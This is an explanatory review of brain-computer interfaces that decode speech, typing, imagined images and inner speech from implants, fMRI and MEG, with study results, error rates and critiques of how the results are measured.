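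After 19 months, more than 90% of the electrodes on each of the implant's four arrays could still detect spikes. Card and colleagues also compared the pattern of speech activity across electrodes on different days, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. On three of the arrays, the score stayed above 0.6 even for days more than 18 months apart. The fourth array had responded little to speech from the start.

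Simpler outputs need less maintenance. *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces* (2026) describes a person with ALS who controlled a computer with six spoken commands for three months without recalibration. Another used an implant at home for about seven years. Telling six commands apart is far easier than decoding free speech, so a signal that has drifted somewhat may still be good enough.

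### Typing with fingers that cannot move

People can also communicate through attempted hand movements. In an earlier study, a man with a spinal cord injury imagined writing letters with a pen. According to *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation*, he reached 90 characters a minute, with 94% accuracy in real time and over 99% after autocorrection.

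The newest system of this kind uses an ordinary keyboard layout. Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues (*Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis*, 2026) tested it with two participants in BrainGate, a long-running trial of brain implants that also includes the Stanford and Davis speech studies. Each key corresponds to one finger moving up, moving down or curling, for a total of 30 movements across two hands. A neural network estimates which movement the person is attempting, and a language model based on short runs of characters or words corrects the result.

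Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (March 2026) describes a typing interface that was calibrated with as few as 30 sentences. One participant, a man with a spinal cord injury, reached 110 characters, or 22 words, a minute with a word error rate of 1.6%, about as accurate as an able-bodied typist. The other participant, who has ALS, typed up to 47 characters a minute (Nature Asia, 2026).

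Thirty sentences were enough to start typing with the implant, but reaching top speed took practice. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* (2026) reports that the faster participant began at 30 to 40 characters a minute, then roughly tripled his speed while his accuracy stayed stable. The decoder's design did not change, and daily recalibration only compensated for drift, so most of the gain probably came from him learning to use the implant to type.

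### Producing a voice instead of text

Conversation is slow when a system waits for a finished sentence before reading it out, and text leaves out the speaker's tone. In 2025, teams led by Littlejohn and by Wairagkar each reported an implant that synthesises speech continuously while the person is still trying to talk. A network can map brain activity directly to short units of sound, which a second program turns into a voice. *Brain2Speech-Net* (2026), a decoder of this type, builds on Wairagkar's finding that the recordings also contain information about prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech.

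Live voice synthesis cannot change a sound it has already played, whereas a text decoder can revise an early word once later words make another reading more likely. Live synthesis therefore gets less help from a language model and depends more on the quality of the recording.

*Simultaneous speech and gesture decoding for multimodal communication in paralysis* (Brosler, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two people at UCSF who controlled an avatar's speech and gestures at the same time, with vocabularies of five and ten phrases. Decoders trained on speech alone did worse when the person also attempted a gesture, because the two activities overlap in the brain. Adding examples of speech combined with gestures to the training data largely solved this. A decoder can therefore become less accurate, even with a deliberate, well-recorded signal, when the person does something its training data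 didn't include.

### The company trials of 2026

Companies are now testing implants that could become products. Wires through Harrell's skin connect his implant to a rack of computers that keeps him at home. Paradromics' device is fully implanted and transmits wirelessly (Paradromics, 2026). In September, the company announced that its first participant, a woman with motor neuron disease, had used it to talk to her grandchildren by phone. It said the system decoded her first freely chosen sentence, "Okay, I have a lot to say", without errors. The company gave examples but no speed or error rate.

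Neuralink reported on October 28 that one participant with ALS reached 75 words a minute in the first week, with a word error rate of 5.8% (凤凰网, *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破*, 2026). The company did not specify the test, so it is unclear whether the participant was copying prompts or speaking freely. Neuralink plans to include about six people in the trial, which mainly measures safety over 12 months.

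| Decoder | What the person attempted | Vocabulary | Words per minute | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2023 | Speech with voice | 125,000 | 62 | 23.8% |
| UCSF, 2023 | Silent speech | 1,024 | 78 | 25.5% |
| UC Davis, 2024 | Speech with voice | 125,000 | 32 | 2.5% |
| UC Davis, 2026 | Speech with voice | 125,000 | 31 | Under 1% |
| UC Davis, 2026 | Silent speech | 125,000 | 50 | 3.5% |
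| BrainGate typing, 2026 | Finger movements | Keyboard | 22 | 1.6% |
| Neuralink, 2026 | Speech, style not stated | 125,000 | 75 | 5.8% |

Each row describes one person, and the three UC Davis rows describe the same man. Neuralink's result is impressive for a first week, since the Davis decoder had an error of 9.8% on its second day. But speed and accuracy depend on how well participants can still move their mouths and how fast they choose to speak, so the table can't be used to rank the devices.

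### A message, not a private thought

These decoders recover what a user is trying to say or type. In both the Stanford and the Davis study, the network tended to confuse phonemes that the mouth forms in similar ways, as you would expect if it was decoding movement commands. The meaning of the sentence affects the output mainly through the language model.

Users can also keep a sentence private in several ways. Harrell's system waits until it detects attempted speech, and in the 2024 tests it rarely detected speech by mistake. He can correct the text before he has it read aloud, and a privacy mode stops the computer from saving any data.

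The boundary between attempting and imagining is not always clear. One of the UCSF participants only imagined the gestures, and Harrell said that he eventually stopped thinking about his hand and moved the cursor by "intuition". Both still meant to produce an output. Inner speech also produces signals in motor cortex, though weaker ones than attempted speech, so keeping unspoken words private depends on how engineers train the decoder as well as where surgeons place the electrodes.

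## Decoding language from outside the skull

Implants require brain surgery, which few people would accept without a serious medical need. Recordings from outside the skull avoid the surgery but are much noisier. The best non-invasive sentence decoders use either fMRI to recover the gist of a story someone is hearing or MEG to recover the letters someone is typing.

### The gist of a story from fMRI

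Earlier non-invasive decoders typically handled only single words or short phrases, according to Physics World. In 2023, a group at the University of Texas at Austin published one that could output continuous text (Tang, LeBel and colleagues, *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*). The group scanned three volunteers while each listened to 16 hours of spoken stories.

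The blood response to a word takes about ten seconds to rise and fall, and at normal speaking speed a person hears more than 20 words in that time. Working backwards from the blurred images to the words is very hard, but predicting the images from the words is manageable. The team therefore fitted an encoding model to each volunteer that predicts the activity of each voxel from embeddings of the last few seconds of speech.

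The decoder uses this encoding model in a loop of guessing and checking. An early GPT language model generates likely next words from the words guessed so far. The encoding model then predicts the scan that each extended sequence would have caused.

The decoder then scores each sequence by how well the predicted scans match the recorded ones. The score is the logarithm of the Gaussian likelihood that Naselaris and colleagues used for photographs, summed over successive scans. The decoder keeps the best-scoring sequences, the language model extends them again, and the process repeats until the end of the recording. A separate model uses activity in hearing areas to estimate how many words to add at each step.

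Suppose a surviving sequence ends with "she got into the", and the language model proposes "car" and "bath". The predicted scans for the two may differ only slightly at first, so the decoder keeps both sequences, and later brain images can reverse their early ranking. The language model acts as the prior because the decoder tests only the words it proposes. *Decoding Continuous Character-based Language from Non-invasive Brain Recordings* (2024) also keeps a set of candidates, but builds them from written characters.

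When a speaker in one story said "I don't have my driver's license yet", the decoder's output was "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". The pronoun is wrong and few words match, but the meaning is close. This is why the word error rate was 92–94%, barely better than the language model's rate of about 96% without any brain data. On BERTScore, which compares meaning, the output beat chance at 72–82% of time points. But output can beat chance without being accurate, and many passages were still wrong. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre noted that the decoder made mistakes even after 16 hours of training recordings from each person.

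### Imagined stories, silent films and resistance

Tang and colleagues also tried the decoder on content it had not been fitted to. In one test, the volunteers silently told themselves five one-minute stories, then told them aloud to provide transcripts. The decoder's output for each imagined story resembled the right transcript more than the other four. This is striking for a decoder fitted only to heard speech, but picking one of five prepared stories is far easier than transcribing an unknown thought.

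In another test, the volunteers watched short films without dialogue, and the decoder produced rough descriptions of the events. Some of the activity it relies on must therefore reflect meaning that speech and pictures share. This makes the decoder more flexible, but it also makes its output ambiguous, because the same sentence could come from something the person heard, watched or imagined.

The decoder performed barely above chance on a person when the team had fitted it to other people's recordings, although later work has made transfer to a new person more practical.

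The decoder also depended on the volunteers' cooperation. The team asked them to resist it while listening to a story by silently counting in sevens, naming and imagining animals, or telling themselves a different story. Naming animals and telling a different story both made the decoder significantly worse. When volunteers heard two stories at once and paid attention to one, the output was closer to the story they attended to. The team tested only three people and one decoder, and a later decoder might be harder to resist.

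### Decoding typed letters with MEG

MEG is fast enough to follow individual finger movements, so a decoder can try to identify the exact letters a person types. Lévy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 35 healthy volunteers in Spain, all skilled typists, for Brain2Qwerty, the decoder described in *Brain-to-Text Decoding*. Twenty had MEG sessions and twenty had EEG sessions (five did both), and each session provided a little under an hour of data. The volunteers read a Spanish sentence one word at a time, waited 1.5 seconds and typed it from memory, without seeing the letters appear. The keyboard had silver springs because ordinary ones would have disturbed the magnetic recording.

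The first version of Brain2Qwerty has three parts. A convolutional network, which detects local patterns in the signal, predicts each key from half a second of data around the key press. A transformer revises these predictions using the rest of the sentence. A language model based on short runs of letters in Spanish Wikipedia then corrects the result.

With MEG, the system got 32% of characters wrong on average, ranging from 19% for the best volunteer to 45% for the worst. With EEG, it got 67% wrong, and the output was rarely comprehensible. The language model could also correct typing errors. When one volunteer typed "EK BENEFUCUI SYOERA KIS RUESGIS", the system output the intended sentence, "EL BENEFICIO SUPERA LOS RIESGOS" ("the benefit outweighs the risks"). Such corrections are useful for communication, but they also mean that a flawless sentence can contain letters the person never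 typed.

The version published in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2026 reports lower error rates of 29% with MEG, 65% with EEG and 18% for the best volunteer, according to i-SCOOP's *Brain2Qwerty v2 turns brain activity into typed sentences*. The improvement does not seem to come from new recordings. Red Sky Alliance's *What are you thinking*, a summary of the published paper, gives the same 35 volunteers and the same rounded character counts as the preprint. However, the reported training time rose from about 12 hours to 18, on a different graphics processor. The team therefore probably retrained the model on the same data, and the three-point difference suggests how much a score can depend on the training run.

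The first version also needs the time of each keypress, so in principle it could learn from the rhythm of typing instead of brain activity. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) tested this by replacing the MEG data with synthetic signals that preserved the arrangement of the time windows. Accuracy fell from 34.9% to 6.8%, where chance was 3.45%, so timing explains very little of the result. This accuracy measure gives every character equal weight, including rare letters that the decoder almost never gets right, so it is lower than you would expect from the character error rate.

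### From characters to whole sentences

Meta released the second version in June 2026. In *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026) recorded nine people for ten hours each while they typed a total of 22,000 sentences. This time the sentences were in English, and the volunteers heard them instead of reading them.

*Text Without Typing*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains how the new system works at three levels:

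- **Characters:** An encoder converts the continuous recording into a sequence of letters and spaces. It uses connectionist temporal classification, the method that speech implants use to handle unknown timings, so it doesn't need to know when the person pressed each key.
- **Words:** The predicted spaces divide the sequence into words. For each word, a small network called an aligner averages the encoder's internal representations of its letters. It learns to bring the result close to the embedding that Qwen3, an openly available language model, uses for the true word.
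- **Sentences:** A fine-tuned version of Qwen3 receives both the letters and these word embeddings, and outputs a corrected sentence.

The word embeddings matter because a string of letters discards information. If the encoder's output is ambiguous between "cat" and "car", the letters show only the higher-ranked word, but the embedding can retain some evidence for the other.

The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* gives the average error rates with and without the language models:

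| Output | Character error rate | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 28% | 55% |
| Encoder with letter statistics, as in version 1 | 26% | 43% |
| Full version 2 | 31% | 39% |

The encoder's errors must be clustered. If they were independent, a character error rate of 28% would make about 80% of five-letter words wrong, but only 55% of words were wrong. Some sentences come out nearly perfect and others are mostly nonsense.

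The large language model improves word accuracy but lowers letter accuracy, because it produces fluent English even when the recording contains little usable information. For the participant with the worst results, it turned "cars are not allowed on this road" into "had she not fallen down the stairs". Unlike a garbled string of letters, this sentence gives the reader no sign that something went wrong.

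The full system's word error rate is only four points lower than that of the same encoder with version 1's letter statistics, so most of the progress comes from the encoder and the larger dataset. According to *Myovox* (2026), which decodes speech from face muscles with a similar design, the Brain2Qwerty team also concluded that the encoder's quality largely determines final performance.

For the best participant, the word error rate was 22%, with 28% of sentences decoded perfectly and 47% containing at most one wrong word. Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) rounds the 47% up to "more than half". Meta also compares the average word accuracy of 61% with 8% for other non-invasive methods. The 8% appears to come from the Texas fMRI decoder, whose best word error rate was 92%. But that decoder was recovering the meaning of heard stories, so the comparison greatly exaggerates the improvement.

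### Does it work in real time?

The volunteers finished typing each sentence before version 2 reconstructed it. Meta's announcement describes the system as capable of real-time sentence decoding, but The Next Web's *Meta's AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) reports that it cannot work in real time. The paper supports The Next Web's account, since its abstract applies "real-time" to the MEG recordings and reports no live decoding. The Decoder's more detailed account of the paper also lists real-time operation as still missing.

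The Next Web is also out of date in saying that the design needs to know exactly when the user presses each key, which is true only of version 1. Removing that requirement was necessary for live use because a paralysed user would have no key presses to record. The remaining problem is that the final stage corrects whole sentences, which delays the text. Implant users also wait a second or two for their final text, so a short delay would be acceptable if the rest of the system could keep up with the recording.

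### More data, and AI agents that tune the decoder

The error rate falls roughly in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the amount of training data. *Text Without Typing* puts the encoder's character error rate at about 50% with 20 hours of recordings and 25% with 90 hours. This works out at

CER ≈ 50% − 11.5% × log₂(hours / 20)

or about 11.5 percentage points for each doubling. If the trend continued, 180 hours would bring the error rate to about 14% and 360 hours to about 2%. These are rough extrapolations from two points, and the line must flatten somewhere because error rates cannot be negative. It had not flattened by 90 hours, though, so collecting more data is an obvious way to improve the system. Each further gain of the same size needs twice as much data as the last.

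The hours of recordings can come from several people. For the median participant, a decoder trained only on that person's recordings had a word error rate of 66.5%, compared with 47.8% for one trained on all nine people. The 47.8% median is well above the 39% average, so either a few people were much easier to decode than the rest, or this comparison used a different version of the pipeline.

The team also had three independent AI agents, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, try to lower the decoder's error rate by editing the code and running experiments. The agents found several changes that improved decoding for all participants: label smoothing, which discourages overconfidence during training; modality dropout, which hides one type of input at random so that the model learns to use the others; and a shorter prompt for the language model. Together, these changes beat a standard automated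 search by a clear margin.

The same agents failed when the team gave them an open-ended task, because their extensive rewrites crashed most of the computing jobs. Engineers chose the final configuration by hand. Stronger models have appeared since, so this failure is weak evidence about what agents could do now. Tuning a decoder suits agents well, because every experiment returns a clear score.

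### Why typing works, and what that implies for silent thought

Pressing a key requires a strong, brief command from motor cortex, and different fingers involve slightly different patches of that cortex. In the first Brain2Qwerty study, a simple linear classifier distinguished left-hand from right-hand key presses with 74% accuracy using MEG. When the full system got a letter wrong, it tended to choose one nearby on the keyboard. Typing also gives researchers good training labels because the keyboard records every letter.

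The decoder may be picking up more than finger movements. The team trained and scored it on the letter that the person should have typed, even when they hit the wrong key. On those mistakes, the convolutional network picked the intended letter 29% of the time, compared with 48% for correct key presses. Always guessing the most common character would be right about 14% of the time. The signal may therefore contain some trace of the intended letter, although the half-second window also includes activity from neighbouring key presses, which could help the network guess.

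Live Science's *New AI model converts your thought into full written speech* quotes Alexander Huth, who co-led the Texas fMRI study, calling the first version "a real step in decoding". The headline overstates the evidence, because the volunteers were moving their fingers. Someone who thinks a sentence without typing it sends no commands to their fingers, and neither study tested this.

People with paralysis are an intermediate case because they can attempt to type. *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* shows that an implant can decode typing from attempted finger movements. Nobody has shown that MEG can detect these attempts well enough from outside the head. The MEG classifier was most accurate about 40 milliseconds after the key press, so it may also have used the brain's response to the movement, which would be absent or different in someone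 who is paralysed. Mantegna, Elvers and colleagues (2026) say in *The 2026 PNPL Competition* that there is currently no clear path from decoding typing to a system for patients who cannot move their fingers.

### Measuring progress on heard speech

Brain responses to heard speech are easy to record and label in large quantities, though they provide no finger movements to decode. In an early success, Défossez, Caucheteux and colleagues (2022), in *Decoding speech from non-invasive brain recordings*, matched three seconds of MEG to the speech the person was hearing. The right segment was among the top ten of 1,594 candidates up to 72.5% of the time, compared with 0.6% by chance. The candidates included phrases absent from the training data.

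Decoding single words is harder. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025) pooled data from 723 people who read or heard a total of five million words. Decoding was easier with MEG than with EEG and easier for reading than for listening, and it improved consistently with more data.

The Parker Jones Neural Processing Lab (PNPL) at Oxford has since built the largest dataset for this task. *LibriBrain* (2025) contains more than 50 hours of MEG from one person listening to Sherlock Holmes audiobooks. Its successor, *LibriBrain100* (Mantegna, Jayalath and colleagues, 2026), has 104 hours. About 80 hours come from the original listener, and 32 other people contributed about 40 minutes each. The new material includes sentences designed to cover the sounds of English and 30 podcast stories of the kind used in the Texas fMRI study.

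The lab also runs a public competition. In 2025, 155 teams registered to detect speech and classify phonemes. The 2026 competition asks for words. Given a stretch of MEG, the decoder ranks 50 candidate words, and the main score is

(1/50) Σ_k R_k

where R_k is how often word k appears in the decoder's top ten when the person actually heard it. Every word counts equally, so a decoder cannot do well just by recognising "the" and "and". The Deep track tests the listener with 80 hours of data. The Broad track tests people with 40, 20 or 10 minutes of released training data, and eight people with none. Entrants had to beat these reference scores to win a prize:

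| Track and reference decoder | Right word in top ten | Right word first |
|---|---|---|
| Deep, d'Ascoli and colleagues' decoder | 73.2% | 25.6% |
| Broad, MEG-XL | 43.0% | 6.2% |
| Broad, d'Ascoli and colleagues' decoder | 33.1% | 5.1% |
| Guessing | 20% | 2% |

The Oxford group pretrained the MEG-XL model on about 300 hours of MEG from 800 people, which helps when there is little data from the person being decoded. The model's reference score covers only the 32 people with released recordings.

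The top-ten scores make the decoders seem better than they are. The organisers also estimate how much information each decoder provides per word of everyday English, including words outside the list of 50. The Deep decoder provides 0.22 bits per word and MEG-XL 0.014, both far below the one bit in a reliable yes-or-no answer. Timing may also have raised the Deep decoder's score, because it processes neighbouring words together, and synthetic signals containing no brain activity can score well above chance on this kind of task.

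Submissions closed on 15 October 2026, and the organisers planned to announce the winners on 1 December. Outside the competition, Yang and Duan's *Technical Report on RUNE* (2026) reported an average top-ten score of 64.1% for the 80-hour listener across four types of speech, compared with 47.2% for the published MEG-XL baseline. Much of the gain came from correcting two bugs in the released code, which raised the score from 53.0% to 60.2% with the same training set-up. One bug had left dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, switched on during testing.

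Another 5.8 points came from differences between Yang and Duan's training set-up and the published one. A better rule for ranking the candidates added 3.8 points. The old rule never put "the", "of", "we", "for" or "she" in the top ten, even though the recordings contained useful information about some of them. The new rule recovers these words, but it doesn't put the right word first any more often. RUNE processes neighbouring words together, so timing may contribute to its score too.

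Transcribing heard speech without a list of candidates is much further from working. Yang and colleagues describe a system called NeuGPT that improved the overlap between its words and the true ones but still had a character error rate of 99.8%. They also warn that some studies test on new recordings of sentences the model saw during training, which is easier than decoding an unfamiliar story. The Oxford group left a transcription baseline out of LibriBrain100 because it judged that no single result would be stable enough to serve as a reference. The group is now collecting recordings of inner speech, since a person who needs a decoder to communicate has to produce words, not just hear them.

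## Decoding imagined pictures, dreams and inner speech

Imagined words and pictures are harder to decode than heard or seen ones. The brain signal is weaker, its timing is uncertain, and the experimenter cannot check what the person imagined. Researchers have made the most progress with content that people imagine on instruction. They have also detected traces of words that people say silently to themselves during tasks such as counting. Nobody has yet reliably decoded free thought into sentences.

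### Why imagined content is harder

When a person looks at a dog, activity spreads from early visual areas to higher ones. When they imagine a dog, signals travel largely in the opposite direction, from frontal and higher visual areas back to the early ones. Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026) review the evidence in *Seeing Without Seeing* and conclude that activity in early areas is coarser and weaker during imagination than during perception. Areas that represent meaning respond more similarly to seen and imagined pictures. A decoder trained on seen pictures is therefore more likely to recover what someone imagines than exactly how it looks.

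The delay between an instruction to imagine something and the mental image varies from trial to trial, whereas a photograph appears on a screen at a known moment. Averaging over trials of imagery therefore blurs brain signals that change quickly. Inner speech adds another problem, because people often imagine a sentence faster than they would say it aloud.

Without a record of the imagined content, researchers have to score a reconstruction against a stand-in, such as a photograph that fits the instruction. Suppose the instruction is "a dog on a beach", the reference photograph shows a retriever, and the person imagines a poodle. A perfect reconstruction of the poodle would lose points for not being a retriever. If d measures the distance between two images, Zhang and colleagues show that the error in the score has a limit:

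|d(R, C) − d(R, S)| ≤ d(C, S)

A reconstruction of an imagined picture is scored against a reference picture, which may differ from what the person imagined. The score can be wrong by as much as the mental image differs from the reference, and nobody can measure that difference. More trials don't solve this, because the mental image may differ from the reference in the same way every time.

Decodable activity may not correspond to an experience. People with aphantasia cannot voluntarily form mental images, but Zhang and colleagues describe a study that decoded what such people were trying to imagine from activity in their primary visual cortex. The activity patterns did not match those for seeing the same things, whereas in other people they did.

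### Pictures recalled from memory

The standard test of imagined pictures is NSD-Imagery, which contains brain recordings from the eight volunteers in the Natural Scenes Dataset. They memorised six simple shapes, six photographs of scenes and six words, such as "banana", each paired with a letter. In the scanner, they saw a letter and imagined the matching item. Researchers apply decoders trained only on the volunteers' responses to photographs to these recordings.

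In *MIRAGE*, Kneeland, Torrico Villanueva and colleagues (2026) had 500 people judge reconstructions from several decoders. Each judge saw the target picture and two reconstructions by the same decoder, one from the recording for that target and one from a recording for another item of the same type, so chance was 50%. Both reconstructions used the same volunteer's recordings and the same image generator, so a decoder could not score well just by producing realistic pictures.

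| Decoder | Shapes, seen | Shapes, imagined | Scenes, seen | Scenes, imagined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 80.8% | 73.9% | 87.7% | 83.2% |
| MindEye1 | 79.3% | 71.0% | 89.3% | 82.3% |
| Brain Diffuser | 71.8% | 68.2% | 88.5% | 82.7% |
| iCNN | 75.9% | 66.8% | 73.2% | 70.0% |
| MindEye2 | 75.5% | 50.2% | 90.6% | 64.8% |

MindEye2 was the best decoder for seen scenes and the worst for imagined ones, so a high score on photographs is weak evidence of how well a decoder will handle imagery. MIRAGE, a decoder designed for imagery, lost only about seven points on shapes and four on scenes. It also scored 77.7% on the imagined words, which had no reference picture, and produced an image of a cat for "mammal".

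MIRAGE is simpler than MindEye2. It uses ridge regression instead of a neural network, and its image embedding has 768 numbers instead of more than 400,000. It also predicts a text embedding, because seen and imagined pictures produce the most similar activity in areas that represent meaning in a language-like way. When the team replaced parts of MIRAGE with parts of MindEye2, the scores fell. Kneeland and colleagues suggest that the more complex networks overfit, learning details of the training recordings that do not carry over to imagery.

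The results fit the idea that decoding loses less of a picture's meaning than of its appearance when the picture is imagined rather than seen. MIRAGE's margin above chance with human judges was 83% as large for imagined pictures as for seen ones, but its pixel correlation fell by more than half, from 0.221 to 0.104.

The test is also fairly easy. If match scores follow bell curves, a two-way score of 83% would correspond to picking the right scene out of six a little over half the time. The volunteers had already seen five of the scenes repeatedly, and the researchers averaged recordings over several attempts to imagine each scene. The example pictures in the paper are the best-scoring of ten reconstructions, so typical ones look worse.

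These results come from fMRI. Zhang and colleagues found no EEG or MEG study that scored reconstructions of imagined pictures against a reference image. Existing datasets make such a test difficult. In the largest public EEG dataset of visual imagery, volunteers see the target picture for four seconds shortly before they imagine it, so a decoder could be using activity left over from seeing or remembering it.

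### Scenes that people have never seen

Recalling a photograph is different from imagining a new scene. Zhang and colleagues found that, in literature published up to September 2026, every reconstruction scored against an image was of a picture the person had already seen. For *AVID*, a dataset on imagining new scenes released in November, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded nine people for about 67 hours in total while they listened to descriptions in Mandarin and imagined the scenes with their eyes closed. Each description came from the caption of a source picture, which the volunteers did not see during the task.

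The researchers trained four existing image decoders on these recordings. One set of descriptions covered 800 everyday scenes, and the team held some back for testing. They compared each reconstruction of a test scene with the right description and a wrong one. Reconstructions from the best decoder, MindEye1, matched the right description better 68–71% of the time, depending on the measure, compared with 50% for guessing. Some reconstructions showed the right kind of scene, but many missed objects or added others.

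Another 400 descriptions, also divided into training and test sets, specified simple details, such as an object's colour and position. An AI model checked whether the reconstructions contained these details. For each detail, the table shows the best decoder's score, averaged across seven people.

| Detail | Best score | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 35.6% | 25.8% |
| Position | 35.3% | 20.0% |
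| Identity of the object or symbol | 3.4% | 1.1% |

The descriptions stated these details, so differences between the imagined scene and the source picture cannot explain most of the errors.

It is also unclear how much of the signal came from a mental picture. Each description took up four to six seconds of an eight-second imagery period, so the recordings mix listening, understanding and imagining. Shen and colleagues removed the areas that respond to speech and, in a stricter test, those specialised for language. Decoding still worked to some extent, but other areas can also represent a sentence's meaning without a picture. Early visual cortex made up only about 5% of the data.

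Training decoders on more than one kind of input may help. In *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI*, Nikolaus, Mozafari and colleagues (2026) scanned six people while they looked at images and read short descriptions. Decoders trained on both could outperform those trained on only one when applied to captions and imagined scenes.

### Captions for remembered videos

A decoder can also describe imagined content in words. Horikawa (2025), in *Mind captioning*, scanned six people for about 17 hours each. They watched 2,180 short, silent videos, and online workers had written 20 captions for each video. Horikawa set aside 72 videos for testing and used the rest to fit a ridge regression that predicts caption embeddings from whole-brain activity.

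The method then searches for the text w whose embedding φ(w) best matches the embedding ẑ decoded from the brain:

ŵ = argmax_w corr(φ(w), ẑ)

The search starts from a meaningless placeholder and runs for 100 rounds. In each round, the program hides or inserts words, a language model suggests words to fill the gaps, and the program keeps the best-matching versions. Unlike the Texas story decoder, which adds words to the end of a sentence, this method can revise any part of it.

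When volunteers watched a video, the method used the decoded description to identify it among 100 candidates about half the time. In the recall test, volunteers read a description of one of the 72 test videos, closed their eyes and replayed the video in their minds. The method then identified the right video nearly 40% of the time for the best volunteers and less often for the others. Chance was 1% in both tests. The recall test is harder than the Texas group's test, which involved choosing among five imagined stories, but the main scores use averages of five viewings or recalls.

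Reading the description could have affected the result, because the blood response lasts for several seconds, so Horikawa also decoded the reading period. Accuracy was lower than during recall for all six people and close to chance for most. Reading alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result, although people may have started imagining the video while they read.

Shuffling the words in the descriptions made it harder to identify the video, so the word order carried some information about who was doing what. But the videos mostly showed ordinary events, and Horikawa did not test whether the method could tell "a man bites a dog" from the more common "a dog bites a man".

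Excluding data from the brain's language areas reduced accuracy only slightly. Horikawa hopes the method will help people with aphasia, who have lost language abilities through brain damage, but all the volunteers were healthy. The decoder's output also depends on the captions. Their writers were told to focus on visible content, so its output rarely includes feelings or impressions.

### Inner speech in motor cortex

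Inner speech is easier to decode with implants. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, studied four people with electrodes in motor cortex. The first two were the woman and the man whose attempted speech the Stanford and Davis teams had decoded. The third had speech and movement problems after a stroke, and the fourth had ALS and could move only his eyes.

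The researchers first tested seven short words. A simple classifier using one electrode array in the Stanford participant identified 98% of the words correctly when she tried to say them aloud and 73% when she imagined the mouth movements, with chance at 14%. Three of the participants then used inner speech to produce whole sentences in real time. With a 50-word vocabulary, their word error rates were 14%, 24% and 33%. The 14% error rate was for the Davis participant, whose error rate for attempted speech was 0.44% with a vocabulary of the same size.

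Two participants also tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, with error rates between 26% and 54%. Each test had only 15 to 29 sentences, so the exact rates are uncertain. The decoders had trained on up to an hour of inner speech along with earlier recordings of attempted speech. All three participants preferred inner speech because it took less physical effort, even though it was often less accurate.

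Decoders trained only on attempted speech could also decode inner speech better than chance in all three people tested, because inner speech produces weaker versions of the same word patterns in motor cortex.

There was also a difference that did not depend on the word. To measure it, the team mixed attempted and inner speech in the same blocks, so that drift in the recordings could not explain the result. They then calculated the average activity for attempted speech, c_A, and for inner speech, c_I. The direction from one to the other is

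v = (c_A − c_I) / ‖c_A − c_I‖

Kunz and colleagues call this the motor-intent dimension. They removed it from each recording x by subtracting the part that lies along v:

x′ = x − (x · v)v

A classifier still identified the words about as well, but it more often confused attempted speech with inner speech. The participant who could move only his eyes also showed the difference. A decoder can therefore use this signal to tell whether someone is trying to speak, even when no movement is visible.

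### Imagined speech from outside the skull

Non-invasive decoding of inner speech is much less advanced. In *Zero-Shot Imagined Speech Decoding via Imagined-to-Listened MEG Mapping*, Maghsoudi and Shamma (2026) tried to decode imagined speech using recordings of heard speech, which are easier to label. They recruited 17 musicians, who are good at keeping time, and had them memorise two melodies and two excerpts from a poem. During MEG recording, the musicians heard and imagined each piece while following a clock-shaped visual metronome.

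The method uses one model to convert a recording of imagined speech into a prediction of how the recording would have looked if the person had been listening to the speech. A second model, trained only on heard speech, then ranks 76 words by how well they match the predicted recording. The researchers tested the system on people whose data they had left out of training.

The right word ranked higher than chance for every person, though well below the level for heard speech. In a simpler test, a classifier was 72% accurate at identifying which of the four pieces a person heard. For imagined pieces, accuracy was 30%, not clearly above the 25% expected by chance. It rose to 34% after conversion, which was statistically significant, but the conversion recovered little information.

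The system was tested on people whose data it had not been trained on, but everyone imagined the same two excerpts from a poem. The metronome may have revealed how far into an excerpt a person was, which could have let the system identify words from their timing. The study compared the system's word rankings with random guessing, which does not rule this out. Success on an unfamiliar poem would be stronger evidence that the method can decode imagined words. All the conversion models improved with more training data, so larger datasets may help.

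### Words that arise during a task

Kunz and colleagues also looked for inner speech that they had not told participants to produce. The Stanford participant memorised three arrows, such as up, right, up, and then moved a joystick in those directions. The researchers could decode each arrow's direction better than chance from activity in a speech area before she moved. The signal could have come from silently repeating "up, right, up" to remember the sequence, or from planning the hand movements.

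The team ran further tests to separate these explanations. Decoding failed when she had to remember a single arrow or a drawing of three connected lines. Both tasks involved similar movements but gave her less reason to use words. Decoding improved when the researchers asked her to remember arrows verbally instead of visually. A second participant showed a weaker effect, which appeared only once it was time to move.

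In another task, two participants counted shapes of a particular colour in a crowded grid, without being told how to count. The researchers then applied a decoder trained on instructed inner speech, limiting its output to number words. The decoded numbers tended to increase during each trial, by about 0.5 per step for one person and 0.3 for the other. A perfect transcript of someone counting one by one would increase by 1 per step.

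The output was much less informative without this restriction. Each grid contained 10 to 20 target shapes, but with the full vocabulary the decoder produced an average of only 0.45 number words per trial for one person and 2.0 for the other. It produced even fewer number words when they silently said ordinary sentences. The experiment shows that a speech decoder can pick up silent counting, but the transcript would be of little use to someone who did not already know that the person was counting.

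### Free thought and dreams

Kunz and colleagues also asked participants to think about something, such as a favourite film quote or food, without telling them which words to use. The decoder produced more words after prompts meant to elicit verbal thought than after instructions to clear the mind. Most of the output was gibberish, with occasional plausible phrases. The team did not publish the output, partly for privacy and partly because nobody could tell whether it matched what the participants were thinking.

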